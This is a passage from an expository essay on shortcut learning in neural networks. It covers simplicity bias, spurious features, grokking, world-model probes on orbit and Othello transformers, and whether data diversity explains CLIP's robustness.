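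Another version of the test used pictures with a handwritten digit on top and a vehicle below. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these pictures perfectly and ignored the vehicles. This result is less striking because the digits were also the better guide in practice. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached only 95.4% accuracy.

In one test, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while every banded feature predicted it perfectly. Fully connected networks still scored only about 95% on held-out data, and they fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. A search over four training settings didn't change this. The bias toward the simple feature therefore lowered accuracy even on the original distribution.

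How far this carries over to natural data is uncertain. Shah and colleagues conjecture that shortcuts in real datasets are simple by their definition. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that such studies had to use partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide one for networks with one hidden layer.

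### Exceptions fitted by noise

The networks in that last test got between 98% and 99.9% of their training examples right. The simple feature alone could get only 95% right, so the networks had probably fitted many of the exceptions one by one. Puli and colleagues show that even a linear model can do this, and that it can keep the model from eventually relying more on the task feature than on the simple one.

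They used the two-feature example, but made both features ten times larger and added 298 inputs of random noise. The shortcut again agrees with the label 90% of the time. They trained the model on 1,000 examples, and it got all of them right. On new data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it got fewer than 40% right, and it was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training data.

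About 100 of the 1,000 training examples conflict with the shortcut. Each has its own random pattern in the 298 noise inputs, which the model can use to recognize it. Suppose the model sets the noise weights to the sum of these 100 patterns, each multiplied by its example's label. Each conflicting example's match with its own pattern then moves its score about 298 in the right direction (before scaling the weights down). The other patterns add a random amount, typically around 170, to every example's score. With more noise inputs, the effect of the match grows in proportion to their number, while the random amount grows only with the square root of that number. The shortcut and the memorized patterns together can therefore fit all the training data with smaller weights than the task feature needs. New conflicting examples don't match the memorized patterns, so the model follows the shortcut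 and gets them wrong.

Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the task feature if conflicting cases are rare enough, there are enough noise inputs and the shortcut is large enough. This does not require more weights than examples, since their linear model had 300 weights and more examples than that. They blame the pursuit of large margins for the reliance on the shortcut and propose loss functions that push all examples towards the same score. In that linear model, only the task feature can produce equal scores.

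Shah and colleagues, by contrast, wanted larger margins. In their data, a network that combined the simple feature with all the banded ones would have put more distance between the classes and been harder to fool with small changes to the input, but training did not find that solution. Both findings can be right, because whether a large margin is desirable depends on which features produce it.

### A proof for the XOR problem

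The linear examples don't show what happens when a network has to build the task feature itself. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed such a case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two differ. This rule is called exclusive-or, or XOR. A staircase light with a switch at each end follows the same rule, so you can't tell whether the light is on from the position of one switch. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label except in a share λ of cases, and the remaining numbers are random.

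The study used a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units that sees fresh examples at every training step. The shortcut's weights grow exponentially almost from the start. The weights for the XOR rule also grow, but their initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about √d, because neither of the rule's two numbers helps predict the label without the other. Once the shortcut classifies most examples confidently, those examples have little loss left and barely change the weights, so XOR learning stalls. Without the shortcut, roughly the same amount of training would have been enough to learn XOR. As d grows, the accuracy of the network trained with the shortcut approaches 100% on cases where the shortcut works and 0% on the others.

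The theorem requires small starting weights, a small learning rate and large batches of examples. Its most restrictive assumption is that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, so conflicting cases become vanishingly rare. The proof also covers only a limited length of training.

When the share of conflicting cases stays constant, the evidence is preliminary but more hopeful. In simulations with d = 100 and enough conflicting cases, the XOR rule overtook the shortcut after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both kinds of case correctly. It didn't discard the shortcut. Some units computed XOR while others still tracked the third number. For a single idealised unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that XOR grows at a rate of

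2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ),

which is about 0.40 when 10% of cases conflict and 0.014 when 0.1% do. As in the two-feature example, rare exceptions make the better rule slow to emerge.

### Classifiers that model the whole input

All these models learn to predict the label from the input, and training has little further effect once any feature does that well enough. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) instead uses classifiers that learn P(x | y), what inputs of each class look like, and then apply Bayes' rule to choose the class that makes the given input most probable. Learning the background alone isn't enough for such a classifier, because it also has to model the bird.

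To classify images, the researchers used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added to an image, and chose the class for which the model removed the noise best. To classify text, they trained a language model on passages that each began with their class, and chose the class that made the words most predictable. Each of the five benchmarks had a standard test and a harder one, which used either the group of cases with the lowest accuracy or data from new places or times. The figures are the percentages of cases classified correctly.

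| Benchmark | Usual test, ordinary | Usual test, generative | Harder test, ordinary | Harder test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair in photographs of celebrities) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides, new hospital) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

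The generative classifiers also beat three methods designed to counter shortcuts on every harder test, though on CelebA the margin was only 69.4% to 68.9%. The researchers chose training settings without looking at the harder tests, which makes the comparison fairer than many. On Waterbirds and FMoW, however, the gain on the harder test was about as large as the gain on the usual test would predict, so it may reflect a better classifier overall more than a different choice of features.

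Model size doesn't seem to explain the results. The image generators had about 15 times as many weights as the smallest ordinary network, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds than smaller ones. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues trained one version of the same architecture to predict the label from the text and another to predict the text from the label. The harder score was 35.7% for the first version and 61.4% for the second. Training the first version to predict the text as well, without giving it the label, made no difference.

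Generative classifiers are themselves biased towards features that vary little within a class. In a linear test with many noise inputs and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, a classical generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. When the researchers made the task feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both tests. Li and colleagues describe the computation needed to use such classifiers, especially the diffusion models, as "impractically high". They also trained every model from scratch, so the comparison doesn't include networks pretrained on large datasets.

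A generative classifier would not necessarily label the stars and moons correctly either. It would learn both that stars have points and that they lie in the top right or bottom left. A star in the top left is then improbable as a star because of its position and improbable as a moon because of its shape, so the classifier's answer depends on which label gives the image the higher probability.

### The case for simplicity

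The bias that produces shortcuts may also be why large networks work at all. These networks can fit randomly labelled training pictures, so they could fit correctly labelled ones by memorising them. Yet they usually do well on pictures they weren't trained on. Shah and colleagues describe a line of research that attributes this to training's tendency to find simple models. They say that most of this work leaves "simple" vague, and that researchers had praised the tendency without examining its drawbacks.

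A simple rule that fits the training data should also work on new examples, because there are relatively few simple rules. At most 2¹⁰⁰ rules can be written in 100 bits, and the union bound that covered a thousand models on one test set covers these too. With 10,000 training examples, the training error of every such rule is within about 6 percentage points of its true error, with 95% confidence. For rules of a million bits, the same formula gives a margin of several hundred points, which guarantees nothing. If training does find something equivalent to a short rule, this bound explains its success on new examples.

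This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. If labels were coin tosses, almost certainly no short rule would fit 10,000 of them. The guarantee is useful because short rules often fit real data, which is a fact about the world. Wolpert makes this point and argues that attempts to prove simpler explanations better in general always rely on a hidden assumption about which problems occur.

A short rule can still be a shortcut, though. The location rule for stars and moons only compares the brightness of the quarters. It is about as short as a rule for pictures can be, so a bias towards short rules does not help to exclude it.

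## What it means to have learned the underlying task

A network that tells stars from moons by their location follows a short rule that fits every training picture, yet few people would say it had learned the task. It is less clear what they would count as learning it. They may want correct answers over the training distribution, which a held-out score measures. They may want correct answers in every case the task covers, including stars placed where moons appeared in training. Or they may want the model to derive its answers from the structure that generates them, as someone who can add works out 37 + 48 without having memorised the answer.

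A model can meet one of these standards and fail another, as the location rule does. A model can also use the right structure and still make mistakes, like a pupil who understands long division but misreads a digit.

### Grue emeralds and complete lookup tables

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue" to show how little past observations settle about new cases. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, such as the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined in 2030 or later.

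Like the location rule, the grue rule is accurate over the training distribution, including any emeralds held back for testing, but it fails on later emeralds, which are also part of the task. It also doesn't use the structure behind the answers, because emeralds get their colour from traces of chromium or vanadium, which the date doesn't affect.

Goodman argued that whether a color word needs a date in its definition depends on the vocabulary people start with, so the date is not a reason to reject "grue" as contrived. Suppose "bleen" is the reverse of "grue", meaning blue if examined before 2030 and otherwise green. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen". Goodman thought that we are entitled to prefer "green" because people have long used it in predictions. The rule a neural network learns from its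 training data also depends on how people present that data, including the units they choose for each feature.

A lookup table can get every answer right without using any structure in the task. Suppose the task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and a table of all the answers takes up about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. The table is right for every pair but does no adding, and changing one entry would leave the others as they were. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversational version, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length. Freeborn (2026) notes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that sceptics compare neural networks to this machine.

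Freeborn separates memorising from understanding by the length of a description. A hypothesis H compresses the data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L(D) is the number of bits needed to list the data, L(H) the number needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) the number needed to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves open. The rule "add and take the remainder" fits in a few hundred bits and leaves nothing to fill in, while the table saves nothing. Freeborn adds that compression isn't enough for understanding, because a shortcut compresses the training data too.

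| | Accurate over the training distribution | Accurate over the whole task | Uses the structure behind the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the training examples | no | no | no |
| Location rule, or "all emeralds are grue" | yes | no | no |
| Complete lookup table | yes | yes | no |
| Addition with remainder | yes | yes | yes |

For most tasks, nobody could build the complete table. Even if every pixel were black or white, a table for pictures of 200 by 200 pixels would need 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries, a number with more than 12,000 digits. A network that does well on new pictures must therefore have found some regularity, but we don't yet know which one.

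### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let him predict its position accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to comets, tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits would also arrive at Newton's law.

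They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They then trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. To make the coordinates resemble words, they divided each axis into 7,000 intervals, and the network had to predict which interval on each axis would contain the next position.

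The network's predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, which means they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Their squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position. The network couldn't have done this by storing its training data, because its weights take up about 3.5 billion bits at 32 bits each, while a plain list of the 20 billion training coordinates would take up about 255 billion.

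Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to output the force on each planet. For our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the others were poor. They next trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula by combining simple operations. Five random samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One of them was

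F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)),

which ignores the distance and the other mass. None of the five contained all three quantities in Newton's law. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that predicts from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

This comparison is somewhat unfair because the transformer was not given the masses. A light planet and a heavy one follow the same path around a much heavier sun, so nobody can work out a planet's mass, or the force on it, from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by adding two known forces from each test system to the training data.

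Two of their other results largely avoid the problem. For our solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the calculation. In another experiment, they trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motion. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, which is still wrong, though the force at least weakens with distance.

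### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities that a network could derive from Newton's laws, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner favours some ways of extending data over others, and they test which ways a trained network favours. The probe requires a world model, which describes the state behind each input. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.

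The researchers make 100 small datasets, each time giving every state a random label of 0 or 1. They train a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compare its predictions for new inputs. They can't mark a prediction for an unseen state as right or wrong, because its label is arbitrary. But a network that works from the state should make the same prediction for any two inputs that lead to the same state.

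Write φ(x) for the state behind input x, and m_D(x) for the network's prediction after training on dataset D. The two measures are

R-IB = Pr( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − Pr( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

R-IB measures how well the network gives the same answer whenever the state is the same. D-IB measures how well it distinguishes different states. A network that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB, so the researchers need both. They rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

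In the lattice test, a walker starts at the left end of a line of positions and can step left, step right or stay put. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second position, so a network that tracks position should treat them alike. With five positions, all five types of network tested always predicted legal moves, but the transformer had an R-IB of only 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were higher when the line had fewer positions.

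In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and turn over any opposing discs they enclose. After the transformer was trained on 20 million games, its top choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while a transformer trained only on the small datasets scored 0.71 and 0.84. On this test, then, training on games did not make the transformer rely more on the state of the board.

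The same training did help with real questions about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict which player had more discs, the one already trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that wasn't. It must have learned a good deal about boards that the probe didn't detect. The probe also covered only the first ten moves of 210 similar openings, so its results may not hold for whole games.

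Much of what the networks learned seems to concern legal moves. The transformer was worse at telling apart different boards that allow exactly the same next moves (D-IB of 0.46) than boards that allow different ones (0.63). Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the board itself. The boards often contained errors but frequently allowed the same moves as the true ones, so the networks had recovered about as much of the board as they needed to find a legal move.

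*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) later showed that an Othello transformer also represents squares that don't affect the next legal moves, though less reliably than squares that do. Training strengthens these representations indirectly, because information about a square may help predict a later move. The network also uses the same weights throughout the game, so a calculation that is useful at move 20 also takes place at move 10.

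*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examined another Othello transformer with a linear readout, which predicts each square from weighted sums of the network's internal activity. The readout was 98.6% accurate when the researchers labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, but only 74.5% accurate when they used black and white as labels. This doesn't contradict Vafa and colleagues' results, because a readout shows that information about the board is present, but the network may not rely on that information when it learns something new.

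### Forces from two positions, ellipses from a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network missed Newton's law because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up, and they made three changes to that setup.

Liu and colleagues first examined how Vafa and colleagues' network represented position. Each axis was divided into 7,000 intervals, which the network received as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from data that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. A linear readout recovered the coordinates from the trained network's representation of these symbols with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points. Without accurate positions, the network couldn't calculate accurate distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers ordinary numerical coordinates.

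Vafa and colleagues had also tried numerical coordinates but found that intervals worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With this noise, numerical coordinates gave better predictions than intervals for every amount of training data they tried.

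Their last change was to limit how many past positions the network could use, known as its context length. Write p(t) for a planet's position at time t, and a(t) for its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. For a short time step Δt,

p(t + Δt) ≈ 2p(t) − p(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt².

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to calculate something very like the force to predict the next one. With a hundred positions it can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve. Liu and colleagues used linear readouts to look for both kinds of quantity inside their networks:

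| Context length | Force (R²) | Shape and direction of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks with longer contexts also predicted orbits more accurately, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

Liu and colleagues' version of the problem was easier in one respect, because every sun had the same mass and a planet's position was enough to determine its acceleration. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the heaviest suns had ten times the mass of the lightest, so a network would need at least three positions to work out how strongly a sun pulls. The reply shows that a transformer can represent Newtonian forces when people choose the right set-up, but Liu and colleagues chose a context length of two because they already knew the form of Newton's law.

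It is doubtful that the ellipse-fitting network failed. Its task was to predict the path of one planet around one sun, and every orbit in that task is an ellipse, so the ellipse rule is correct in every case the task covers. The claim that the network misses the structure behind the answers is also disputable. Vafa and colleagues describe their orbits as simulations of Newton's laws, but they explain in an appendix that they computed them by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time without requiring a force.

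The ellipse rule fails at wider tasks. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new orbit, the force-based network could predict its path from only two positions after the collision, while a network that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions would still be using points from the old orbit. Real planets also pull on one another, so their orbits aren't exact ellipses. By the 1830s astronomers had noticed Uranus straying from its calculated path. In the 1840s they used Newton's law to work out where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to that spot.

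The model that fit ellipses learned the task its data described, which was narrower than the one people interested in physics had in mind. Freeborn treats Kepler and Newton as having different degrees of understanding, which seems a better description than success or failure. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a force-based model could handle radically new situations.

### Addition as rotation

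Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network that did learn the structure of its task. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so that 100 and 50 give 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, for training and tested the network on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as a stored list of the training examples would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

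The network adds in the way a clock does, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. It turns each number a into an angle wa, with w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Adding 113 to a number turns the angle through k full circles and so leaves it unchanged, which takes care of the remainder. The network combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

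cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb).

For each possible answer c, it then calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single value of k separates the answers poorly. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. The network adds up the scores from five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five values count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

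Nanda and colleagues found signs of this method throughout the network. The numbers that represent the inputs vary in regular waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency.

The researchers also altered the network to test whether it relies on these waves. When they removed everything from its outputs except the five main frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was only adding noise. When they removed the corresponding sines and cosines from the middle layer's activity, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving every answer an equal chance. This is stronger evidence than a readout, because it shows that the network needs the waves to get its answers.

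Nanda and colleagues could measure accuracy over the whole task because there were so few possible pairs. Whether the network uses the structure behind the answers depends on what counts as structure, as it did for the orbits. The labels came from ordinary addition, without cosines. But rotations combine exactly as these sums do, so the network has captured how the answers are related, including answers it never saw in training.

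The network could have ended up with a different method. Without a penalty on large weights or some similar pressure, the networks only memorised their training data. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to different mechanisms for the same sums.

Researchers can overlook the structure a network has learned if they look for the wrong one. Networks that learned multiplication with remainders seemed to use a complicated mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to an analysis designed for addition, and shows that the networks turn multiplication into addition by working with exponents. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵, which is 5.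 Vafa and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their probe, which can test only a world model that someone has already proposed.

### The objection that only behaviour matters

A user might object that how a model works doesn't matter if its answers are right. This seems correct for addition with remainder, where a complete table and the rotating network give the same 12,769 answers. Someone who needs only those answers has no reason to care which one supplies them.

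But builders can rarely check every case, because there are too many possible pictures and some cases, like the emeralds of 2030, don't exist yet. Evidence about how a model works helps predict what it will do in untested cases. If Nanda and colleagues had tested only a few hundred pairs, knowing that the network adds by rotation would still have given them good reason to expect correct answers on the others.

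Internal evidence can also reveal changes that don't show up in the scores. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the addition network had a perfect training score and a poor test score, and neither changed much. But Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five main frequencies from its outputs hurt its performance on the training pairs more and more over this period. The network was starting to rely more on rotation and less on memorised answers well before its test score improved.

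The inductive bias probe is itself a test of behaviour, since it only measures what a network does after further training. Someone who cares only about behaviour can therefore accept Vafa and colleagues' results and take them to show that the networks do badly at a wider task that includes learning new things about boards and planets. On this view, the structure behind the answers matters because using it makes a model accurate over a wider task. That seems right for most purposes, provided that people say how wide the task is before they judge the model. It doesn't cover a scientist who wants to use a network to discover an unknown law of nature. Even if the network predicted every observation correctly, the scientist would still have to find out how it does so.

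## Whether more data and larger models remove the problem

Most of the networks described so far are small by current standards, and many were trained on narrow data, such as one hospital's radiographs. A larger model trained on far more varied data might encounter few situations in which a shortcut could fail. The best-measured evidence for this possibility comes from image classifiers, because researchers have tested thousands of them on images unlike their training data.

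### Accuracy on old and new data

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training source against its accuracy on data from a different source. For most pairs of sources, the points lay close to a line, with an R² near 1.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
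|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

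The lines are straightest when both accuracies go through the function Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Miller and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and a linear classifier cuts between them. Its accuracy is Φ(m), where m is the distance from a cloud's centre to the cut, divided by the spread of the cloud. Now let the data change. The distance shrinks by a factor α, the spread grows by a factor γ, and the centres also move in some random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one direction the classifier uses, so that last change hardly matters. This leaves

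Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that was 84% accurate drops to 76%, and one that was 98% accurate drops to 92%, so their ranking doesn't change.

This means that the model with the best held-out score will usually be the best choice under the new conditions too. When Miller and colleagues trained models on anything from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, using more pictures raised both scores but did not change the relation between them, so the models moved up the line without rising above it.

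### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

The models that do rise above the line were trained on different data. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. To classify a new picture, it compares the picture with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the model closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on seven collections of shifted pictures.

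Researchers measure this advantage as effective robustness,

ρ(f) = new accuracy of f − β(old accuracy of f),

where β gives the new accuracy that ordinary ImageNet models reach at the same old accuracy. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, while CLIP models lose about 6. A CLIP model with 75% on the old set would therefore have an effective robustness of about 6 points.

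CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, and in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences. To test whether captions mattered, they recovered the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They then trained one set of models on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two sets were about equally robust, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

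They also trained a network on 15 million varied Flickr photographs with almost no use of language. They got the labels it still needed by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, which worked for about 11% of the photographs. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted pictures, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the pictures accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help only indirectly, by letting researchers collect varied pictures without paying anyone to label them.

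### Puzzles meant to resist memorising

Language models have made even larger gains on tests designed to rule out memorised answers. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The best score verified by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, rose from 3% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. The test's successor, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best verified score was 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

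These results are evidence against the view that such models can only repeat what they have read. They don't show what caused the improvement, because the models changed in size, training data and method, and in how long they work on each puzzle. Scores also depend heavily on the software used to run the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Keeping the test puzzles hidden rules out remembered answers, but a model may still have had long practice on puzzles of the same style, which may or may not carry over to other tasks.

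### When a better score means a worse model

The neat line between old and new accuracy depends on an assumption in the bell-curve model, that the data change in a direction unrelated to what the classifiers use. A shortcut breaks this assumption. Suppose a task feature gives the right answer in 80% of cases everywhere, while a shortcut is right in 90% of the old cases and 10% of the new ones. A model that follows the shortcut in a random share t of cases and the task feature in the rest has

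old accuracy = 80% + 10t points, new accuracy = 80% − 70t points.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the held-out score rises from 80% to 90%, while the score under the new conditions falls from 80% to 10%. A builder who selects a model by its held-out score will therefore choose the one that performs worst under the new conditions.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real datasets on which models with higher held-out scores did worse on data from elsewhere. They point out that studies that follow the common recommendation to choose models by held-out score will miss the models that do best elsewhere. Among Zech and colleagues' five pneumonia networks, those with higher held-out AUCs also had lower AUCs in Indiana, though the Indiana figures were uncertain.

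*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels can also produce a reversal when the data include nuisance features, which are inputs unrelated to the label. One plausible picture is that the model fits its mislabelled examples by giving weight to these irrelevant details. This would reduce accuracy only a little while the details stay as they were in training, but a lot once they change.

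Sometimes a model's accuracy on familiar data does not predict its accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested tumour-detection models on tissue slides from a new hospital. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new slides ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained when accuracy was averaged over ten training runs for each type of model.

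Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the many straight lines found in the usual tests are misleading evidence that reversals are uncommon. A test can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut's relation to the label changes enough to hurt the models that use it. In such a test, old and new accuracy should not rise together strongly, but on most popular benchmarks they do. On this view, the benchmarks show that better models cope better with blur, new cameras and later years, but provide little evidence about reliance on shortcuts.

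### Drawings in the training data

CLIP's robustness may not show that it can handle kinds of images absent from its training data. Researchers had designed collections of sketches, paintings and cartoons to differ from the ImageNet photographs used to train other models. But CLIP was trained on images from the web, where sketches are common, so its training data may have included similar images.

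Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched for the images most similar to each test sketch in LAION-400M, a public web collection that others had used to train versions of CLIP. About 3.1% of the sketches had a near-duplicate there, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. Similarity helped the model, which got 35% of sketches right when its training data contained nothing similar and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate.

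The researchers removed about 8.3 million of the 201 million training pictures, taking out every one that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet picture did, and trained CLIP again. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would have scored only about 14% on the sketches. Near copies evidently explained a small part of CLIP's success, and the paper credited most of the rest to the scale and diversity of the data.

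But removing the sketches of dogs most like the test sketches leaves plenty of sketches of cats, chairs and other dogs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), written a year later by several of the same researchers, disputes their earlier reading. They labelled thousands of web pictures by hand as photographs, drawings or something in between, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the pruned collection turned out to be drawings or other renditions. They then assembled 57 million pictures that were almost all photographs and trained separate CLIP models from scratch on these, on a random web sample of the same size, and on a mixture. They also removed misplaced pictures from the tests.

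| Training pictures (57 million each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and other renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without drawings in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on drawings and none on photographs. Swapping 13 million photographs for renditions restored all the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. Adding more photographs didn't close the gap. On most of the drawing tests, a model trained only on photographs reached about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on the same number of random web pictures. Both models improved with more data, but this ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million pictures. We can only guess whether it would hold for billions of pictures, though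 the researchers see no sign that it wouldn't.

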